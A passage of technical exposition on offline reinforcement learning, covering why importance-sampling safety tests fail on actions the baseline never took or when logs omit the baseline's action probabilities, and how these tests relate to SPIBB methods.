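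Importance sampling can't assess actions the baseline never took. Thomas and colleagues show that trajectories with such actions count as having the lowest possible return, so the lower bound remains valid but may be far too low. If the baseline is deterministic and the new policy departs from it at some point in every run, every recorded trajectory gets a weight of zero, and the test rejects the policy however good it is. Hallak and colleagues had a related problem in Taxi, where almost no recorded trajectory was possible under their deterministic new policy. They had to give every action a probability of at least 5 percent to make importance sampling usable.

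The test also needs the baseline's true action probabilities. Suppose the operators saw X when they chose an action, but the log omits it. The probability of a, estimated from the log alone, is then 0.525 in every episode, and the weighted estimate for always taking a is 0.86 again. Recording each action's probability when the action is chosen would avoid this problem. Otherwise, the user has to assume that no unrecorded variable influenced both the actions and the outcomes. Verifying that assumption takes explicit causal knowledge, according to *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

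Any offline algorithm can supply the candidate policy, so a factored SPIBB method could do so without a new proof. However, the papers by Thomas and colleagues predate SPIBB. In *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021) treat SPIBB and importance-sampling tests as two families of methods and extend both to problems with several reward signals. None of these papers proposes using an importance-sampling test as a final check on a factored SPIBB policy.
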